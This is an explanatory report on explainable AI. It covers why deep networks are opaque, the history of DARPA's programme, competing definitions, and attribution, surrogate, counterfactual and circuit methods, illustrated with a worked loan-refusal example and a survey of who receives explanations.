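# Explainable AI: what it explains, to whom, and whether developers must understand a model first

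## Deep learning, opacity and how the field began

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of this research concerns machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a model until it fits a set of examples, and no programmer writes down the rules. Deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, are the hardest to explain. They recognise images, run chatbots, help doctors read X-rays and help banks assess loans, so people ranging from engineers to patients want explanations of them.

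Opacity was less of a problem in older AI. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed hand-written rules and could print the ones that had led to a conclusion. A deep network has no such list of rules. People often call it a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. Even the engineers who built it do not understand this, although they can inspect everything inside it.

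### How training produces a black box

A deep network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and outputs numbers, such as a probability that the applicant will repay. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is to replace negative totals with zero, which makes the unit's output max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

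The weights start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. The developers then supply examples with known answers, for instance thousands of past loans and a record of who repaid. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers into a single number, L. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. The training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

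w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. The program updates all the weights at once, using one small batch of examples after another, until the loss stops falling.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not normally choose the values of the weights. They therefore do not fully determine how the system solves its problem. This makes the method attractive, because training can find solutions that nobody would have thought of, but it also makes the resulting system hard to understand.

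Developers can read every weight in a model, and even print every multiplication it performs for a given input, but that is not enough to understand it. One obstacle is size. A person can easily follow three nested yes-or-no questions but not a million, even if each question is just as plain, and large language models have billions of weights. The weights also interact. Consider a single unit that computes max(0, 2a − 3b). When b is 1, raising a from 1 to 1.4 changes nothing, because the total stays below zero. When b is 0, the same rise lifts the output from 2 to 2.8. So even in one unit with two inputs, there is no single answer to how much a matters. Zednik adds that networks often form internal representations of abstract properties, which do not map neatly onto individual weights. Someone who reads the weights one by one may therefore miss what a good explanation would cite.

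Tracing how a weight got its value is no easier than working out what it does. The value can depend on the network's random starting point and the order of the training examples, so developers who train the same network twice on the same data can end up with different weights.

Zednik borrows a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. On this definition, anyone who calls a system a black box should say for whom. A bank clerk may need to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know how it turns inputs into outputs. Zednik notes that developers usually have access to the weights, yet are often the first to call for further explanation.

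### Secrecy, training and scale

Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, which is quoted in *Suspect AI* (2020), a paper on emotion-recognition technology. Companies and institutions may conceal how a system works. Most people lack the technical training to read code. And the mathematics of machine learning, which optimises over very many dimensions at once, does not match the scale and style of human reasoning.

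Burrell's sources of opacity call for different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as a case of secrecy. It is a fairly simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, but trade-secret law protects it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing, with written warnings, even though the court could not verify the method. Forced disclosure would fix most of this problem. Where people lack the training to understand what is disclosed, they also need education or an expert who can translate. Neither disclosure nor this kind of help solves the opacity that comes from a deep network's scale and form. This is the only one of Burrell's sources that also affects developers, since they know the secrets and can read the code.

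In practice, the sources of opacity mix. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity can hide ordinary secrecy. An organisation may point to its inscrutable model when it refuses to disclose things outsiders could understand, such as the objective its developers chose. Designers may even pick an opaque system where a transparent one would do nearly as well. So when a company says that nobody understands its model, it is worth asking which parts it means.

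### DARPA's programme

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" was in use years before the field became popular. van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, used it for a military training simulation that could explain the behaviour of its computer-controlled characters. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the later spread of the term to DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. The timing is consistent with that account. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications and found that interest in explaining AI models took hold across research only from 2017. Deep networks were spreading in the same years, so DARPA was probably not the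 only cause.

On 11 August 2016 the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), presented the plan in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to researchers who might bid for funding. He listed questions that users might ask an AI system: why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The explanations were meant for end users who depend on the system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. Helping users correct the system's mistakes was a much lower priority. The slides marked it with a "perhaps", and the evaluation plan listed it as extra credit.

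DARPA named the program with its users in mind. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that they preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because they wanted effective explanations for people and were interested in the psychology of explaining. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying psychological theories. DARPA foresaw three strategies: changing deep networs so that they learn more explainable features, training models that are easier to read, and probing a finished black box to infer a simpler model of it. The program assumed a trade-off in which the most accurate methods are the least explainable. DARPA illustrated this with a chart labelled notional, meaning that its points came from judgement rather than measurement.

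The programme ended in 2021, and its managers judged the results to be mixed. They had dropped the plan to test every system on common problems because a variety of approaches and domains seemed more valuable. The psychology team produced useful descriptions of how explaining works but could not turn them into a computational model. Training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved its performance, which is some evidence against the assumed trade-off between performance and explainability, though the reported gains were too small to refute it. Turek, who succeeded Gunning, reported in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that one technique borrowed from explanation methods raised accuracy at telling bird species apart from 82.3% to 85.0%, and aircraft types from 87.5% to 88.9%.

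About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek reported that they preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of reading them could get in the way. The managers concluded that there is no universal solution, because different people need different explanations. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The programme had started with one group, but by the end Turek's slides showed developers, end users, and policymakers and regulators as separate groups, each with its own use for an explanation.

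*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that DARPA pushed methods for explaining finished black-box models into the mainstream and treated readable models as an afterthought. This is unfair to DARPA's plan, which included readable models as one of its three strategies, but it is a more plausible description of what the wider field went on to do.

### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

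The field's main terms have no agreed definitions. Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others distinguish them in different ways. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report from two international standards bodies, distinguishes understanding a technology from understanding a result. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish a model's structure from its scientific content.

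| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works" | "level of understanding how the AI-based system ... came up with a given result" |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A passive property: how far a model makes sense to an observer | An active one: steps taken to clarify how the model works |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings | Ability to connect those workings to knowledge of the subject |
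| Afroogh and colleagues | Direct understanding of a model by developers and domain experts | Use of a second, approximate model or importance scores to account for a black box |

The differences matter in practice, for example when a network detects pneumonia in X-rays and a tool colours the part of the image that most affected the output. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the coloured image contributes to explainability because it concerns one result. Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretation, with explanation beginning only when somebody connects the coloured region to what doctors know about lungs. They conclude that a model always needs some interpretation before anyone can explain it. Afroogh and colleagues would call the image an attempt at explanation and doubt that it matches what the network computes.

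"Transparent" also has several meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it for a model that people can understand by itself. For Zednik, an opaque system can become transparent once the right analysis gives a person the right knowledge. In Rost's discussion of governance, transparency largely means disclosure.

From here on, this report's usage is closest to that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. An interpretable model is one whose decision rule people can follow directly, because its developers built it that way. Explaining is something an explainer does for somebody else, and an explainer can attempt it with any model. "Transparent" appears only where a source uses it. The established name "mechanistic interpretability" does not fit this usage, because it refers to research that examines a network's internal parts to try to work out the algorithms it has learned, and the networks studied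 are mostly not interpretable models.

### Building a readable model, or explaining an unreadable one

A bank that wants to explain its loan decisions has two options. It can use an interpretable model, such as a tree of five questions about income, debts and missed payments. Anyone who has the tree can work out the decision for any applicant and see which answer would have changed it. Or the bank can train a deep network and then use post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method and leaves the network unchanged. The method might test altered applications and report which changes affected the output. Zednik describes the first approach as avoiding the black box problem and the second as trying to solve it.

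The tree is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot disagree with the model. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. Researchers call the degree to which it reports what the model computes its faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If the explanation is completely faithful, then the model was no black box and needed no explaining. If it is not, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. This seems to overlook that an incomplete explanation can still be right about what it covers, as a summary of a long book can leave out nearly everything and be right about the plot. The argument does establish that somebody has to check which parts of a post-hoc explanation are right, using evidence other than the explanation itself.

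Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. A person can easily read a decision tree with five questions, but not one with fifty thousand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore sort interpretable models by degree. Some are simple enough for a person to work through whole. Others are too large for that, but a person can still understand what each part means. For a third group, people understand little more than the procedure that produces the model.

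Every explanation the bank gives involves an explainer, a recipient, a target and a purpose. A loan officer (the explainer) tells an applicant (the recipient) why the bank refused the loan (the target), so that the applicant can contest the refusal or apply again (the purpose). If the recipient is an engineer instead, the explainer may be a piece of software, the target may be an odd pattern across thousands of refusals, and the purpose is to find a fault.

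The loan officer has probably never looked inside the network, and the engineers who have may not understand it either. The understanding requirement is the claim that anyone who explains a model to others must first understand it. If the claim is true, developers must understand a deep network before they can explain it to the loan officer, and the officer must understand it before explaining it to the applicant.

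## What is explained: one output, a whole model, or the world

How much an explainer needs to understand depends on what the explanation is about. When a bank refuses a loan because a neural network gave the applicant a low score, the applicant wants to know why she got that score. An auditor may want to know how the network scores people in general. An economist may want to know why people in the applicant's position fail to repay. That question is about borrowers, and it would remain if the bank stopped using the network.

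Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* separates explanations of a single prediction from explanations of the whole function a trained model computes. Researchers call the first kind local and the second global. The best-known tools give local explanations, and these can differ for the same output.

### Explaining one refusal

Suppose the bank's network gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant has heavy debt and a short credit history but is otherwise typical. An analyst replaces her debt, her history or both with reference values, here a typical applicant's, and reruns the network after each replacement.

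| Debt | Credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 80 | Approve |
| Hers | Typical | 55 | Approve |
| Typical | Hers | 70 | Approve |
| Hers | Hers | 30 | Refuse |

Her score is 50 points below the reference. Feature attribution divides that loss among the features, but there is no obvious way to do this because the effect of one feature can depend on another. Her debt lowers her score by 25 points if her history is typical (80 to 55) and by 40 if it is short (70 to 30).

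The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953. He wanted to divide a group's winnings fairly among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on his solution. The idea is to start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. The size of a change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For feature i, the Shapley value is

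φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest do not. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

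Debt: ½ (55 − 80) + ½ (30 − 70) = −32.5

History: ½ (70 − 80) + ½ (30 − 55) = −17.5

The two values add up to the full loss of 50. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that express an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The effects must add up to the output, a missing feature must have an effect of zero, and a feature's effect must not decrease when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

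This result leaves open what should replace a missing feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares three common choices: a single reference, an average over many reference values, and an average over only those values that fit the features already known. The loan example uses a single reference. If that reference applicant had the same short history as the applicant being explained, the starting score would be 70, debt would get −40 and history would get 0. Calculating the values exactly can also take too much computation, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. SHAP tools therefore usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

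Shapley values are also easy to misread. A longer history would raise the network's score for this applicant from 30 to 55, but someone who sees −17.5 for history might expect it to rise only to 47.5, which is still a refusal. The −17.5 is an average that includes the effect of a short history on someone with typical debt, and this applicant has heavy debt.

The gap comes from an interaction, which an analyst can calculate separately. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for two features is the score with both, minus the scores with each alone, plus the reference score. Here that is 30 − 55 − 70 + 80 = −15. The Shapley value splits this −15 equally between the two features, so debt gets −25 for its own effect and −7.5 for its share of the interaction, while history gets −10 and −7.5.

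Oh (2026) argues in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that even the interaction value leaves out how a feature acts. Oh's method compares each feature's effect alone with its effect in context, and labels the feature accordingly. The applicant's debt subtracts 25 points alone and 40 in context, so its label would be "amplified". Other features may be "redundant", because the rest already have the same effect, or "gated", because another feature switches them off. In tests on artificial functions, interaction values alone never distinguished redundancy from gating, whereas Oh's labels identified each about three times in four. On eight real datasets, about half of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so equal attributions don't necessarily mean that features act in the same way.

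LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple surrogate model around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the original model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs. Formally, the explanation of an input x is

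ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which features of the original each copy keeps. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets farther from x, at a rate the analyst sets.

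For the loan, suppose the applicant's real file has a weight of 1, each file with one replacement has ½ and the file with both replacements has ¼. The best-fitting sum starts at 86.7 and subtracts 35 for her debt and 20 for her history. It gives her 31.7 points instead of 30 because a plain sum cannot represent an interaction. With equal weights, the same calculation would subtract 32.5 and 17.5, as SHAP does. The −35 therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how the analyst defines "near". Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values in general. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply, even close to the input, that no weighted sum fits it well.

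A counterfactual explanation does not divide up the score at all. It is a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. In the example given by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such statements, a program searches for an input x that minimises

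λ ( f(x) − y* )² + δ(x, x₀)

where x₀ is the original input, y* is the desired output and δ measures the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ, the weight on getting the desired output, until the result is close enough to y*.

The loan applicant has at least two counterfactuals. She would score 70 with typical debt and 55 with a typical credit history, so either change alone would get her approved. Which counterfactual is closer to her actual application depends on how the bank compares pounds of debt with years of history. Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and recommend offering several. This applicant, for example, may be able to pay off some debt this year, but she cannot add ten years of credit history in that time.

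The Shapley values and the counterfactuals are both correct, although they seem to disagree. Debt accounts for almost two-thirds of the lost points, but fixing either debt or history is enough to change the decision, so debt is no more decisive than history. Neither method shows why the network takes off an extra 15 points when both problems occur together.

### Explaining the whole model

One way to learn about a whole model is to collect many local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases for a person to read. But a feature that matters a lot in one case may matter little overall, so the reader still has to guess how the model behaves on other cases.

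A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the original across all its inputs. The developer runs the network on thousands of applications and trains a decision tree to predict the network's outputs instead of the actual repayments. People then read the tree in place of the network. In the loan example, a tree with two questions reproduces all four decisions by refusing applicants who have both heavy debt and a short history and approving the rest. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations that identify the features a model used from those that show how it used them. The Shapley values identify debt and history, whereas the tree also shows how they combine.

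The tree may still be wrong about the network. It ignores the scores, and it may fail on applicants unlike those used to train it. Even a surrogate that matches the network on every tested decision may use different features from the network, if those features tend to occur together. In a criminal justice example from Afroogh and colleagues, an explanation suggested that a model depended on race, but the model more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

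Surrogates and attributions usually describe a model in terms of its inputs. This works for debt and income but is less helpful for images, where the inputs are pixels. Concept-based methods instead describe the model in terms of concepts that people choose, such as stripes. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a well-known example, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to find the direction v in which the activity for stripes differs from the activity for random pictures.

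The researcher then measures whether moving in that direction raises the zebra score. If a is the layer's activity for a picture and h(a) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, the slope is ∇h(a) · v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the slope is positive. This score summarises the network's behaviour over a whole class of pictures, although Páez lists TCAV among the local methods. TCAV cannot reveal a concept that the researcher has not thought to test. The direction may also pick up something that often accompanies stripes in the chosen pictures, such as grass.

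Two tiny networks show what mechanistic interpretability can add by looking at a network's internal parts. Let D be 1 if the debt is heavy and H be 1 if the history is short; otherwise, each is 0.

Network A: 80 − 25D − 10H − 15 · max(0, D + H − 1)

Network B: 80 − 25D − 25H + 15 · max(0, H − D)

Both networks produce exactly the four scores in the table. Network A has a unit that activates only when both problems are present, and subtracts 15 points. Network B has a unit that activates only when the history is short but the debt is not heavy, and adds 15 points back. SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and surrogate trees would give the same results for both networks, because these methods use only inputs and outputs. An engineer who wanted to remove the interaction would need to know which unit to change.

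To study a real network, researchers who analyse circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task together) often start with two inputs that differ in one respect. They run the network on both, then copy the activity of one part from one run into the other. If the output changes, that part probably carries information about the difference. They repeat this for many parts and connections to map the circuit, then propose an algorithm it might follow. They can test the proposal by predicting the effects of further changes inside the network. A circuit typically explains one kind of behaviour, which is more than a single output but much less than the whole model.

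### Explaining the model or the world

All these methods explain what a model does, but people often use them to learn about something else, such as a disease or the causes of debt. Even if the explanation is right and the model works perfectly, the model can still be a poor guide to the world.

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it carries no information about the target on its own but helps to predict it. For example, when a cook weighs flour in a bowl, the scale shows the weight of both. The cook has to subtract the weight of the empty bowl to find the weight of the flour, even though the bowl's weight alone is no guide to how much flour there is.

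Let y be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance unrelated to y. The model receives two features, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. If y is 1 and d is 3, then x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3. With zero as the reference for both features, SHAP gives +4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. So x₂ gets a large attribution even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting y.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how popular methods treat a more general version of this case. SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and several gradient-based methods all gave the suppressor a role. In some versions, the suppressor's weight in the best model was more than twice that of the informative feature, so ignoring small attributions would not solve the problem. A few methods correctly gave the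 suppressor zero, including one that measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the example above, that method gives x₂ zero because the output equals y and x₂ does not vary with y.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build a broader argument on such cases. People use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible features, to make scientific discoveries and to decide what to change in the world. They argue that these uses all assume that an important feature is statistically associated with the thing being predicted. Popular methods do not guarantee this, so they cannot reliably serve these purposes.

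One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusually high. An attribution method would then highlight age. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the good model, or a researcher might wrongly report that the two are related.

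Counterfactuals can mislead in a similar way, because editing a recorded value is different from changing the thing it measures. In the example with y = 1 and d = 3, editing the recorded value of x₂ from 3 to 5 changes the model's output from 1 to −1, although the real y is still 1. If the disturbance itself rose from 3 to 5, x₁ would rise as well and the output would stay at 1.

Haufe and colleagues point out that simple models have the same problem. Anyone can read the formula x₁ − x₂, but someone who does not know where the data came from could easily conclude that x₂ counts against y. Readers can see what an interpretable model computes and still not know what its features mean.

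A natural reply is that attributions are meant to describe only the model. The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂, and changing x₂ changes its output, so an attribution of −3 is correct. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already drawn the distinction behind this reply. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares two versions of SHAP. One fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it gives credit only to features the model uses. The other fills in values that fit the known features, so it spreads credit among features that are correlated in the data.

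Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a refused loan, they recommend the version that is true to the model, because the applicant wants to know how this bank's model scores her. They trained a model on data from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and then set the highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking that was true to the model. This is to be expected, since the test measured the model's own predictions.

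For biology, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends explanations that are true to the data. In a test using gene activity measured in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the data-based ranking found more of those 40 genes than the model-based one. But data-based explanations can also credit a feature that isn't an input to the model. In a model of five-year mortality, body mass index received some of the credit even though the model did not include it, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

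The data-based version does not solve the suppressor problem either. Wilming and colleagues found that it also gives the suppressor a non-zero value. This is because x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known, just as the bowl's weight becomes useful once the scale shows a total.

Afroogh and colleagues, who include Haufe, reject the reply for a more practical reason. They argue that companies offer these tools to doctors and banks and describe the results as reasons and explanations, so people will naturally take the results to be about the world. That is a fair complaint about how people present attributions, but it does not show that the numbers are wrong. I think the reply succeeds for the loan applicant, because the bank's model does determine her score.

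The reply is weaker when a developer wants to know whether a model has a fault. Suppose an attribution method highlights a watermark on a set of photographs. The network may be using the watermark as a shortcut because it appeared mostly on one kind of picture, or it may be subtracting the watermark to recover the picture underneath. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that attribution methods alone cannot tell these cases apart. A shortcut will fail on new pictures without the watermark, but in that study, models trained on data where the watermark carried no information did equally well with and without it.

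Haufe and colleagues raise the same problem for audits of discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance at work, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. An auditor who sees only the weight cannot tell which. Even if the attribution is completely right about the model, the auditor still needs to know how the features are related in the data.

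### Training data and the surrounding system

An explanation can also cover the training data. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explaining how a model used the features of a case from explaining how the model came to use them that way. They find that researchers have largely neglected the second kind of explanation. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a coloured image can show which part of the turtle affected the output. An account of the training data might suggest which other objects the system will mistake for weapons, and how to fix the error.

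Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case in which both kinds of explanation were useful. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The reason was in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection, which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

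Other methods look for the training examples that most influenced an output. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. That would take a full training run for every example, so researchers usually estimate the effect. For the loan network, this could help explain the extra 15 points. The penalty might come from thousands of past borrowers with heavy debt and a short history who failed to repay, or from only six such borrowers, five of whom failed to repay because of bad luck. The Shapley values would be the same either way, but the bank would have much less reason to keep the penalty if it were based on six people.

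Some explanations lie outside both the model and its training data. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes recording whether each claim in an explanation rests on the data, the model or the output, so that people can trace its source. Explaining the refusal in the loan example also requires the bank's own rules. The network produced a score of 30, and the bank refused the loan because it required 50. If the bank had raised its threshold from 25 to 50 the week before, that change would explain the refusal better than anything in the network. Such a change would also be a reason for caution about counterfactuals, because advice to pay off debt holds only while the bank keeps the same model and threshold.

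The fault may even be in the application. If a clerk typed an extra zero into the applicant's debt, SHAP could correctly show that debt lowered her score by 32.5 points, and she would still not know what went wrong. An employee who compared the file with her bank statement could explain the mistake without knowing anything about the network's weights.

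## Who receives explanations, and who is owed one

An applicant, a loan officer and an engineer may each want a different explanation of the same loan refusal. Researchers have listed the recipients of explanations and argue about which ones the field should serve first. Lawmakers have given some recipients a right to an explanation.

### Who the recipients are

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that calling a system interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom. They describe six roles, all of which are involved in a loan application. Creators build the system, either at the lender or at an outside company. Operators enter the applicant's details and receive the output, and executors decide what follows from it. They count customer-facing staff as operators, because senior employees have already set the rule that turns a score into a decision.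 The applicant is a decision-subject. Past borrowers whose records trained the model are data-subjects, and a regulator or ombudsman who investigates the lender is an examiner.

Creators want explanations so they can improve the system. Operators want to be sure they gave it the right data, and executors want to make good decisions. Decision-subjects want to challenge a decision or get a better one next time. A data-subject may want to know what would happen if a lender deleted her record. A deep network would stay the same until somebody retrained it, while a model that compares each applicant with stored past cases would change at once.

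An examiner needs to see the explanation the applicant received. Recreating it later can be difficult, because lenders update their models, and SHAP tools that estimate values from a random sample may give slightly different numbers on each run. The simplest solution is to store every explanation with the decision.

Later that year, the same five researchers drew up another list in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), sorting people by motive into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They borrow software engineering's distinction between verification, which means checking that a team built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking that it built the right system. Developers and theorists mostly want to verify, so they need explanations that refer to the network's internals. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does,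 and post-hoc explanations, such as a set of similar past cases, often suit them better.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) lists five groups: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who put a system into service. The lists overlap roughly as follows.

| What the person wants to do | Tomsett and colleagues | Preece and colleagues | Langer and colleagues |
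|---|---|---|---|
| Build, test or repair the system | Creators | Developers | Developers |
| Find out how deep networks work in general | Creators | Theorists | Not listed |
| Work with the outputs | Operators, executors | Users | Users |
| Run an organisation that relies on the system | Executors | Users | Deployers |
| Contest or change a decision about themselves | Decision-subjects | Users or ethicists | Affected parties |
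| Control the use of their data in training | Data-subjects | Ethicists | Not listed |
| Audit the system or make rules for it | Examiners | Ethicists | Regulators |

All three lists include developers, but they classify the applicant differently. Preece and colleagues mostly group people like her with the staff who use the system and the director of the company. This hides a conflict of interest. As Tomsett and colleagues point out, a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model well will game it, so it has a reason to tell her less than she would like. The conflict is sharper in their military example, where the decision-subject is the target and would like to know how to avoid recognition.

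Langer and colleagues also collected more than 100 publications that recommend explanations as a way to meet people's needs. Few of these had tested whether explanations do so. Sixty-seven asserted that explanations could help with trust, the most common aim. Another eleven tested this, and only two of those found clear support. For legal compliance, 35 made the claim and none tested it. When a publication did not say which group had a need, Langer and colleagues assigned one, mostly by common sense. The lists are therefore reasonable guesses about what people want.

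*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that lists like these confuse what people know with what they need. The lists reserve detailed debugging tools for model builders, who know most about machine learning, although an auditor with much less expertise might want the same detail. They also treat roles as fixed. Tomsett and colleagues had a related difficulty with their own medical example, where they debated whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the system's advice, or the patient, who usually makes the final decision about treatment.

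Asking people which explanations they want does not always help. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team of data scientists who built a system for clinicians. The team interviewed the clinicians first but learned little about which explanations they needed. The clinicians started to describe their needs only after trying a basic working version, and the team learned more by watching how they reacted to it.

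### Developers or users

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reduce long lists of recipients to two cultures, which they think are easier to remember and apply. RED XAI is for developers, who use explanations for research on data, exploring models and debugging. BLUE XAI is for users and covers responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. The names use letters from these terms, and the colours also come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. Developers read explanations mainly during training and can use complicated ones as long as they are faithful, while users read them once the system is in service and need them to be simple.

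Biecek and Samek want more work on explanations for developers, partly because even popular tools such as SHAP and LIME are hard to understand without technical training. The loan applicant's Shapley values, which are easy to misread, are an example. They also complain that reviewers expect researchers to test every new method on ordinary users. This makes it harder to publish tools for experts, even though customers never see a debugging tool's output. Finally, an explanation can make lay people trust an untrustworthy model, whereas a developer who finds a fault can fix it for everyone.

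Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had made almost the opposite complaint seven years earlier in *Explainable AI*, arguing that most researchers were building explanations for themselves. They took the idea from Alan Cooper, a software designer who blamed bad software on programmers designing for people like themselves. The experts who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what will make sense to someone else, so Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to start from what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation, and to test their methods on people.

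To support this, Miller and colleagues checked a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 research papers on the topic, eleven cited no relevant social science, four cited some, one built its algorithm on it, and they could not classify the last one. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that researchers could test, but only four of those used experiments with people. They call the survey illustrative, and it is much too small to measure the whole field.

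Miller and colleagues saw too little attention to users, while Biecek and Samek see too much. Some of this difference may be due to the years between the two papers, but the two groups also studied different things. Biecek and Samek examined highly cited review articles from 2023, which discuss the field's aims and often mention trust and fairness. Miller and colleagues examined how researchers designed and tested their methods. Researchers can easily promise to help the public while building tools that suit themselves. Biecek and Samek quote a similar complaint from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who said that papers talk about trust or fairness and then, half the time, produce a set of feature scores.

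The review articles are also weak evidence that explanations for developers are neglected. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that companies may keep their best debugging tools secret to preserve an advantage over competitors. If so, published research covers only part of the work done for developers.

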